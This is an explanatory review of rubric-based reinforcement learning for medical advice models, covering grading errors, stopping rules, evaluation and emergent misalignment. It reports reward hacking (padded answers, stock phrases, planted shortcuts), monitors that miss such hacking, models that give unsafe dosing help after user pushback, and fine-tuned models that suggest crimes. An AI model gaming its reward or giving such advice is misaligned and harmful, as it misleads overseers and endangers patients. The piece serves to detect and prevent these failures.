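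The panel also makes mistakes. Its members had macro F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.81 against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, and 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the "exploitation" may therefore be panel error, and the strong grader may look good partly because it shares the panel's biases. The experts graded answers from older models, not from the trained policies. Each combination of subject and grader had only one training run.

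### Three ways to get credit for missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error:

| Grader's error | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the dose and the minimum time between doses | Gives only the dose |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Asks where the patient lives | Says only that guidelines differ by region |
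| Accepts something related | 29.4% | Recommends a blood test for coeliac disease | Recommends a test for wheat allergy |

The example about where the patient lives comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). The patient had asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. The answer included neither a question about location nor a schedule, but the grader still marked the location criterion as met. The other two examples are made up to illustrate the errors.

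The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both graders, and those shares barely changed during training. A team can therefore look for these errors before training starts.

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training, had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, and gave the edited answers to two graders. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit, so removing the required content made surprisingly little difference to GPT-4o-mini's grading.

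One such mistake can reverse a GRPO update. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the grader wrongly adds 0.2 to the last one. Its advantage changes from −1 to +1.41 and the advantages of the two best answers fall from +1 to 0, so the update favours an answer that left something out.

### Gaps in the rubric

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits what makes it worse. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

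The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none, which probably made the difference between the models look larger. No clinician compared the answers. However, all three models on the panel rated the trained policy lower on factual correctness, and a bias against long answers would not easily explain that.

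The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content to an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that ask for content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second group that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

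Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more content criteria tended to be longer and make more claims, including more false ones, though this is only a correlation. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the content criteria (a correlation of −0.01). The extra false claims therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims overall, but each false claim can still mislead a patient.

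Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, and on its prompts the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This is consistent with the imbalance causing the decline, but the result comes from the same policy answering different questions. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so how they are combined also matters.

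### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three leading models to mark every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric for each of 300 test prompts and writes ten answers. The software then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

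gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric's help. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such answers unaided. Here is a simplified example in which every token has the same probability:

| Checkpoint | Token probability with rubric | Without rubric | Gap |
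|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| Step 200 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.11 |
| Step 300 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.22 |

The gap is closest to zero at step 200, so the team would stop the run and go back to that checkpoint.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising until or nearly until the end.

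The researchers also calculated how much panel score a team would lose by using the gap to choose a checkpoint, for medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak grader. Checkpoints chosen this way scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on a 100-point scale, while those with the highest training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it. The gap was clearly the better guide, though even the largest loss was small by this measure.

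The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while answers the policy wrote without it never scored above 0.38. In both subjects, answers lengthened more under the weak grader, where the gap stalled or reversed, than under the strong grader, where the gap kept improving, so longer answers don't explain the signal.

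The gap's main weakness is that it measures progress on the rubric's criteria, whatever they are. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. A team can therefore use the gap to spot grader error, but not to detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Experiments with planted faults

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately adding a known fault to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that contained a chosen shortcut. They tested four shortcuts on HealthBench and four on general instructions, and the model learnt to exploit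 six of the eight.

They dated the start of hacking to the point where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the shortcut had passed set thresholds. These are the HealthBench results:

| Shortcut that earned the bonus | Start of hacking | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.4 |
| A stock closing phrase, such as "feel free to ask" | Step 91 | 44.4 |
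| Good wishes or a reassuring ending | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| A particular layout | None found | Not reported |

The untrained model scored 42.8. A team that compared it with the policy rewarded for reassuring endings would have seen a small improvement and could easily have missed that the fault had removed most of the possible gain.

Hacking tended to begin earlier when the shortcut already appeared in good answers. Reassuring endings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, whereas self-praise was more common in poor ones. This suggests that a fault that rewards ordinary politeness may lead to hacking sooner than one that rewards something odd, though six runs are too few to be sure.

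Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could find the start of hacking from the training logs. The detectors saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and, in most cases, the total reward, but not the bonus. The most accurate detector was the researchers' own agent, a language model that can sample answers, run calculations and return to earlier checkpoints:

| Detector | Runs in which it found hacking | Total error in steps |
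|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same language model | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| Claude Code with three different Claude models | 6 of 6 | 269 to 420 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 for the three it found |

The log-reading agent located the start of reward hacking to within seven steps in all three HealthBench runs, at a cost of about five cents per run. The fixed monitor judged three answers at each of 16 checkpoints and looked at each checkpoint separately. It missed the hacking in all three runs, even when it could see the reward. One reply that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every reply ends that way.

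A human auditor can use the same approach as the agent. They compare answers from early and late in training, pick out a suspicious habit, count how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read more answers from around the point where it starts to spread.

Wang and colleagues scored the agent only on the six runs with hacking, so they didn't measure how often it raises false alarms. The agent also examined complete logs after training had finished, so its accuracy during training is unknown. A planted bonus for a phrase is also easier to spot than a grader that overlooks missing medical advice.

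### What to log at each checkpoint

A team can get much of the benefit of a panel from one stronger grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

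The change in the difference between the two graders' scores matters more than its size. A grader that is always 20 points too generous would shift its whole curve upwards but wouldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger grader could still become less accurate as the model's answers change, so people have to read some of the answers.

The table lists what to log, and whether researchers have tested each measurement during training or its use here is an inference:

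| Measurement | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether the policy is still learning to score higher | Tested, but misleading alone |
| Stronger grader's score on new prompts | Whether the gains depend on the training grader | Tested |
| Exploitation rate, or the share of criteria that only the training grader credits | Which criteria the grader gets wrong | Tested |
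| Self-internalization gap | When progress towards the rubric stops | Tested in one study |
| Comparison with the original model, without a rubric | Problems that the rubric leaves out | Tested with language models as judges |
| Length, number of claims and repeated phrases | Padding and stock phrases | Tested as signs of hacking, not as stopping rules |
| Clinicians' reading of a sample that includes high-risk cases | Errors that all the automatic graders share | Inferred |

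A model that interviews patients also needs a log of procedural failures, such as deciding after a single question. The studies took most of their measurements every 20 to 50 training steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts to calculate the exploitation rate. These are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested which schedule is best for medicine.

### When to stop

Three divergences should stop a run:

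- Training reward keeps rising while the stronger grader's score on the same rubric stalls or falls. Several experiments have shown this pattern, and a peak in the self-internalization gap supports the same decision.
- The stronger grader's score rises with the rubric, but judges without the rubric increasingly prefer an earlier checkpoint. Researchers have measured this disagreement, but its use as a stopping rule is an inference.
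- Average scores rise while clinicians find more dangerous answers in high-risk cases. This rule is also inferred, and here the team shouldn't wait for a trend if a new kind of dangerous answer appears.

Scores go up and down by chance, so for the first two divergences a team needs to decide in advance how long to wait before stopping. One possible rule is to stop after three checks in a row without a new best score, then restore the best checkpoint. In the medical run with the weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the HealthBench score every 50 steps. It peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then was 0.291, 0.282 and 0.285 at the next three checks. The rule would have stopped this run at step 350 and restored the checkpoint from step 200. The run with the strong grader would have continued to the end. The choice of three checks is an inference. A team should test the final model on different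 prompts from those it used to choose the checkpoint.

### What to repair

The logs also help a team decide what to fix:

| Pattern | Likely fault | Basis for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader gives credit that stronger graders refuse under the same rubric | Grader | Tested |
| Stronger graders prefer the new answers with the rubric and the old ones without it | Rubric | Tested with language models as judges |
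| The policy repeats a mistake in the reference answers, or fails on a kind of case that is rare in training | Data | Inferred |

The best-supported repair for **grader errors** is a stronger grader, which kept the medical exploitation rate at 15–21%. If that is too expensive, the team can change how the grader gives credit. Fan and Yoon ask the grader for three scores: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The reward uses the lowest of the three, so an answer that scores 1 for satisfaction and 0 for content earns nothing. Their full method raised HealthBench Hard results by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but it also revised the rubrics and made other changes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the scoring rule.

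Some rubric flaws are simple to fix. Fan and Yoon give the example of changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which leaves the grader less room to accept a vague remark about regions.

A rubric can also penalize false content. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. A wrong dose therefore scores lower than no dose, whereas a yes-or-no criterion scores them the same. This change raised the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4, with one training run per method. The result doesn't show whether judges without a rubric would also prefer the answers.

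Yang and colleagues tried ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. In their 8-billion-parameter medical run, ignoring half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The best checkpoint scored about the same with or without the method, so stopping early would have worked about as well. With a smaller model, the score rose from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, but a repeat run scored only 23.1%. The evidence that this method helps in medicine is therefore weak, and a team that tries it should probably never leave out the emergency criteria.

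Teams can look for gaps in a rubric before training as well. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bad answers that earned full marks, then revised the criteria until those answers lost marks. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons on general writing and chat. Nobody has tested the method on medical advice, where a clinician would need to check that each "bad" answer really is bad.

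**Repairing the data** means correcting the reference answers or adding the missing cases. Earlier experiments with wrong answer keys and missing high-risk examples support making these repairs, but no study has tested them after a training run was stopped.

After any repair, it makes sense to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, because later checkpoints already include the unwanted behaviour. The team should also add answers from the stopped run to the set that clinicians use to validate the grader, since they show which of the grader's mistakes the policy learnt to exploit.

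## Testing whether the trained model is better

The final test needs new cases because the team has seen its monitoring prompts many times during training and used them to choose a checkpoint. The test has to show whether the model gives better advice than the alternatives, and whether it has become more dangerous in the few cases where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

### Making a fair comparison

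The trained model should be compared with both the untrained model and a version that learnt from the same material by supervised fine-tuning. Without the second comparison, a team can't tell whether reinforcement learning was worth the effort. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning made answers more appropriate, while reinforcement learning with summed rewards made them much less appropriate.

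The untrained model should also be given a good prompt, because the team doesn't need the training if one extra instruction achieves as much. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on doctors' requests for specialist advice and found that general models did better when the prompt encouraged complete recommendations.

All the versions then answer the same cases, and a grader not used in training marks their answers on criteria that weren't used in training either. The test settings have to be identical, because small choices can change a score as much as training does. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system built from several Gemini models. It scored 0.627 when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded its answers and 0.659 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Giving an earlier version the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised its score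 from 0.610 to 0.660, although the system itself hadn't changed.

Training needs repeating too. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because the policy samples different answers during training. Suppose three reinforcement learning runs score 0.33, 0.35 and 0.40, and three fine-tuning runs score 0.34, 0.36 and 0.37. A team that ran each method once could have found reinforcement learning ahead by 0.06 or behind by 0.04, even though the averages are almost the same. Asking one trained model each question many times doesn't solve this, since it shows only how much that model's answers vary.

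The team should report results for high-risk cases separately, because an overall average can hide worse performance on them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test cases are high-risk. Training doubles the failure rate on those from 10% to 20%, and raises the success rate on the other 950 by 2 percentage points. The overall success rate still rises by 1.4 points. The team should decide which cases count as high-risk before it sees any results, so that nobody can reclassify a failure as lower-risk afterwards.

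Finally, clinicians should read a random sample of answers and as many high-risk answers as they can. They also need to read answers from the untrained model, without knowing which model wrote each one. The study of heart questions lacked this comparison.

### Controlling for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a team needs to know how much of a gain comes from length. One way to find out is to ask the untrained model for longer answers. Here is an invented example:

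| Model | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Untrained, told to write more | 6,000 | 0.56 |
| Trained | 6,000 | 0.58 |

Training seems to have added 0.08, but the untrained model gets 0.06 of that just by writing more.

HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test based on clinicians' questions, adjusts each answer's score for its length before averaging the scores.

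Researchers can also make the answers equally long before people rate them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of possible diagnoses from Google's AMIE system with lists from primary care doctors. AMIE's lists were usually longer, which could have revealed their source, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length for each patient. They also put the treatment plans into a common format. The raters then guessed whether AMIE or a doctor had written each one and were right 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

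Shortening answers before raters see them makes the comparison fairer, but it can hide padding that the model's users would have to read. It therefore makes sense to have clinicians rate some answers exactly as the model wrote them.

### Training and testing on parts of one benchmark

Many of the experiments in earlier sections trained a model on some HealthBench conversations and tested it on others. This prevents the model from memorising the test answers, but both sets still use the same automatic grader and take most of their conversations from the same source. *Medmarks* reports that the same group of 262 physicians also wrote the rubrics for both.

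A policy can therefore learn what these physicians tend to ask for and how this grader scores answers, and both will raise its score on the test half. The overlap is even closer in HealthBench Consensus, which reuses the same few criteria across thousands of conversations. If those criteria are also used in training, the policy will be tested on the same criteria, only with different patients.

Wu and colleagues checked for a cruder problem, memorisation. They published some of their cases, kept others private, and deliberately trained two models on the public ones. Both models got almost everything right on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a private set exposes memorisation. It probably wouldn't expose a model that had learnt the style of the rubrics, because the public and private cases came from the same process.

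A system can also fit a test without being trained on it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco revised their system repeatedly while measuring it on the same 525 HealthBench Professional cases. They looked at which specialties lost the most points, then added specialist knowledge for three of them. Their final score was nominally higher than that of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians (0.627 against 0.590), but that score doesn't show how well the system would do on new cases.

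A test with different authors, different kinds of cases and a different grader gives better evidence. For instance, a model trained on HealthBench could be evaluated on the test by Wu and colleagues, which uses doctors' written requests to specialists. A team that can run only one outside test should choose one that resembles the model's intended use.

### How many cases rare harm requires

A model that makes no dangerous errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true failure rate were 5%, it would get through 60 independent cases without a failure about 4.6% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times). Sixty clean cases therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 5%. The general formula for the highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

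upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of cases)

This is close to 3 divided by the number of cases, which is easier to remember:

| Cases with no failures | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These have to be cases in which the failure could happen, because 300 questions about sunburn would not measure how often a model misses heart attacks. Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic test had two high-risk cases, and a model that handled both perfectly could still fail on 78% of such cases.

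The cases also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one case show whether the model is consistent, but they provide much less information than ten different patients.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of dangerous answers from 2% to 1%, a team would need about 2,300 cases for each model.

Collecting dangerous cases on purpose makes this more practical, but the failure rate on such a set isn't the rate in everyday use. Suppose a model fails in 5% of emergencies, and one conversation in 200 is an emergency. The model then fails dangerously in one conversation in 4,000. If each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions every week had one conversation, these failures would affect about 57,500 of them.

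### Why exam scores are weak evidence

Medical exams no longer separate good models from bad ones. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and combines medical tests, tried out eight promising tests in autumn 2026. It rejected three tests of medical knowledge because the three best models all scored at least 85% on them. A score of 90% on such a test shows that a model has about as much textbook medical knowledge as other strong models.

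A model can also answer correctly for the wrong reasons. Wu and colleagues cite work in which models scored well on licensing-exam questions about medical images without seeing the images, so they must have relied on clues in the wording.

Changing a question is a good way to test whether a model relies on such clues. Wu and colleagues did this with cases much closer to practice than exam questions. For each of 100 cases, specialists reviewed 20 possible changes, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history, and chose ten that shouldn't affect the advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but performance dropped less for products that search medical references before answering than for general models.

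A team can run the same check on its own model before and after training. If accuracy on the original questions rises and accuracy on the altered ones doesn't, the model has probably learnt something about the questions rather than about medicine. Even a model that passes this check may explain its answers badly, as the *Clinical-R1* experiments showed.

### Answering clinicians and working in records

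*InclusionMed* also rejected HealthBench itself, because the scores of eight very different models were too close together. It kept HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases with rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco. *InclusionMed* graded each model eight times on every case, using GPT-5.4, and adjusted the scores for length. These are the results for the ten models with the best overall scores in the project:

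| Type of question | Median score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3–82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 47.6–64.6 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 38.5–63.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9–63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0–62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6–56.3 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, so a model can sound more competent than it is. The models differed most on safety and ethics, which is a good reason not to rely on an overall score. A median score of 48.8 means that the answers earned about half the available points after the adjustment for length, not that half the answers were dangerous.

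The five tests in *InclusionMed* together contain only 32 patient communication tasks and 34 calculation tasks, so the figures for those two categories are less certain than they look.

Models were least likely to meet the criteria for gathering and clarifying information. They met a median of 66.1% of these criteria, and seven of the ten models did worse on them than on any of the other seven kinds. This fits the evidence from the simulated consultations, where models often decided before they had asked enough questions.

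PhysicianBench tests whether a model can do clinical work in a simulated record system. The model finds information about a patient, decides what to do, enters the orders and documents its work. Eleven physicians reviewed the 100 tasks, which are divided into 670 checkpoints. A program verifies some checkpoints, and a language model marks the others against a rubric. The model succeeds at a task only if it passes every checkpoint in that task.

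The same ten models completed between 33% and 62% of the tasks. Together they failed only about 14% of the checkpoints, but that was enough to fail half the tasks. Models failed a median of 4.9% of the checkpoints for finding the right data and 17.4% of those for carrying out an action correctly, such as ordering the right test.

With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The difference between Claude Fable 5.1 at 62% and Gemini 4 Argon at 59% could therefore easily be due to chance. Larger differences are more informative. GPT-6 Astra had the best scores of the ten models for patient communication and for safety and ethics, but it completed only 46% of the PhysicianBench tasks. A hospital that wants a model to work in its records may therefore need a different one from a company that wants a model to answer patients' questions.

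Neither test focuses on patients who ask for advice themselves. *InclusionMed* started with 388 candidates and ended up with no test designed mainly for such patients. Only 79 of the candidates involved several rounds of conversation.

### How often advice could cause severe harm

The rubric scores above add up good and bad points, so they can't show how often a model gives advice that might seriously injure someone. NOHARM, the test from Wu and colleagues, measures this directly. Its 100 basic cases come from real requests that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in ten fields.

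For each case, the researchers listed plausible actions, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the advice should include the action, and 3 or less means it shouldn't. A rating of 9 marks an action whose omission could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 marks an action that could itself cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

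In the latest version of the paper, which includes tests from May and June 2026, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Products that search medical references had the lowest rates.

The researchers also calculated that a doctor who got no advice and did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model was better than no action on this measure, but this comparison does not show whether it was better than waiting for the specialist.

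The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78). However, it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A doctor might have inferred the action. The figures measure the harm that could result if someone followed the advice as a complete plan, and real harm would probably be less common.

A second reason for caution with this measure is that a newly trained model can add doubtful tests without raising its rate of severe errors, because actions rated between 4 and 6 don't count as harmful. The physicians also left costs out of their ratings. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Since training with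 rubrics often teaches a model to add more of everything, a team should count the tests a model recommends as well as the ones it misses.

### Safety over several turns

Most of these tests grade a single reply. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) looked at what happens when the user doesn't accept the first answer. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations with help from a language model, and two physicians reviewed all of them. In each conversation, someone with a serious condition, such as an abscessed tooth and a swollen face, says they will treat themselves and asks about medicine. Whatever the model replies, the user asks twice more, for example about what doctors usually prescribe or what dose people take.

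The researchers called a reply unsafe if it helped with the plan by recommending a drug, giving a dose or explaining how to get it. A warning in the same reply didn't change the label. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies was:

| Turn | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| First | 26.4% |
| Second | 63.0% |
| Third | 53.1% |

In 71.6% of the conversations, the model gave at least one unsafe reply. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 did best on this measure, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 96.2%. A language model labelled the replies. Two physicians also labelled 400 of the conversations, and the automatic labels matched their agreed verdicts 94.3% of the time.

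Some people will find the definition too strict, because a reply that names the usual antibiotic counts as unsafe even if it urges the person to see a dentist today and the same facts are in any pharmacy guide. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning where they could and gave the models no safety instructions, so a finished product might do better. Newer models have replaced several of the eight tested.

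The drop from the first turn to the second is still hard to dismiss, because the patient's condition was just as dangerous and only the wording of the request had changed. A reward that scores one reply at a time does nothing to prevent this. A team that trains with such a reward should therefore test the model on conversations in which the user pushes back, and count a conversation as a failure if any reply is unsafe.

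### When physicians prefer the model's answers

In June 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of replies written by physicians and several models to typical health conversations. The physicians could take unlimited time and use the internet, but not AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of both the physicians and older models on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. They also found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information.

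OpenAI tested its own product here, but other results are similar. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that physicians' answers scored 0.437 on HealthBench Professional, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.481. Wu and colleagues found that many models working alone scored higher on the NOHARM cases than doctors did, even when the doctors had help from AI.

Raters can prefer a model that often makes severe errors, because studies of preference and studies of harm measure different things. Suppose a model and a physician respond in the same 100 conversations. The model gives the better answer in 90 but a dangerous answer in 3, while the physician gives a dangerous answer in 2. Raters would clearly prefer the model, even though it was more dangerous. In another 100 conversations, the model could just as easily be both preferred and safer. An average rating can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the model's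 harm rate alone.

The conversations also differ. OpenAI chose representative ones, in which emergencies are presumably uncommon. NOHARM uses problems that had already puzzled a doctor, and TAF-MED uses people determined to do something risky. The most useful comparison would count the severe errors that physicians and models make on the same high-risk cases.

### Evidence from patients

A simulated patient answers the model's questions, and the test ends when the model gives its advice. In a clinic, patients leave things out, misunderstand the advice or ignore it, and most also see a doctor, who may disagree with the model. Only studies in real care can show what difference a model makes there.

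Brodeur and colleagues studied AMIE at a clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* has published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. One hundred patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment, and a doctor watched every chat live. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the researchers checked the records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 88 cases (90%) and first on the list in 55 (56%).

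The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. They spoke up three times, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or supplemented up to six chats. By the formula above, 100 chats without a stop are still compatible with a stop rate of 3%. Clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, so it can't show how AMIE would handle many of the cases that worry doctors most.

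Raters who didn't know who had written each treatment plan judged AMIE's plans to be about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient. Many had also read AMIE's chat and list of diagnoses beforehand, so their plans don't show what they would have done without AMIE's input. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE.

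The study also ran into problems that a simulator would not have produced. Two people wanted help with something other than the complaint in their records, one with a pregnancy and the other with mental health. System failures prevented five others from finishing. Halfway through, the researchers had to switch to a smaller, faster model because of long delays.

#### Better advice, similar outcomes

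Randomised trials provide stronger evidence because they have a comparison group. The University of Birmingham describes the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues as one of the first to test whether generative AI changes patient outcomes. The tool tested in the trial, which used GPT-4o, checks a clinician's notes at important moments, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis (Michigan Public, 2026).

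An earlier study of the same tool, covering nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports. In the randomised trial, experts again judged the plans of clinicians using the tool to be better, but treatment failed about as often as it did without the tool.

How clinicians responded to the advice may explain part of this. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. The trial also found no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed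 antibiotics correctly.

Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they randomly varied whether 101 American physicians could use AI on the NOHARM cases. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out good suggestions from the model. If they had included all of its suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own work or the model's. Presenting a model's advice more clearly could help patients more than making the model slightly more accurate.

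AI can also improve communication between patients and doctors, a benefit that doesn't show up in diagnoses or treatment. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, Cheng (2026) reports that patients who received plain-language summaries written by AI before seeing a neurosurgeon said they had better conversations.

None of these studies compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on medical rewards. AMIE used general Gemini models with special prompts and no medical fine-tuning, and the Kenyan tool used a general model that is now old. A clinic could make this comparison by randomly assigning its clinicians to use the model from either before or after the training. It would soon learn which version they found more useful and which version's advice they followed. But even a trial as large as the Kenyan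 one would probably miss a difference that appeared mainly in rare emergencies. To detect that, the team would have to rely on tests with hundreds of high-risk cases and on close monitoring after release.

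## Protecting patients' data and the model's wider behaviour during training

Training can make a model worse in ways the team didn't look for, even if the model does well on every medical test. It may give harmful answers on other subjects, guess where it used to answer "I don't know", or repeat details from a patient's record.

### From bad medical advice to harm elsewhere

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and training on bad medical advice can also cause it.

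Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then tested them on 44 questions, about a fifth of which concerned health. Copies trained on wrong answers gave harmful replies on many subjects, while copies trained on correct answers did not. They repeated the experiment with other topics, and a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. On average across the topics, subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss them.

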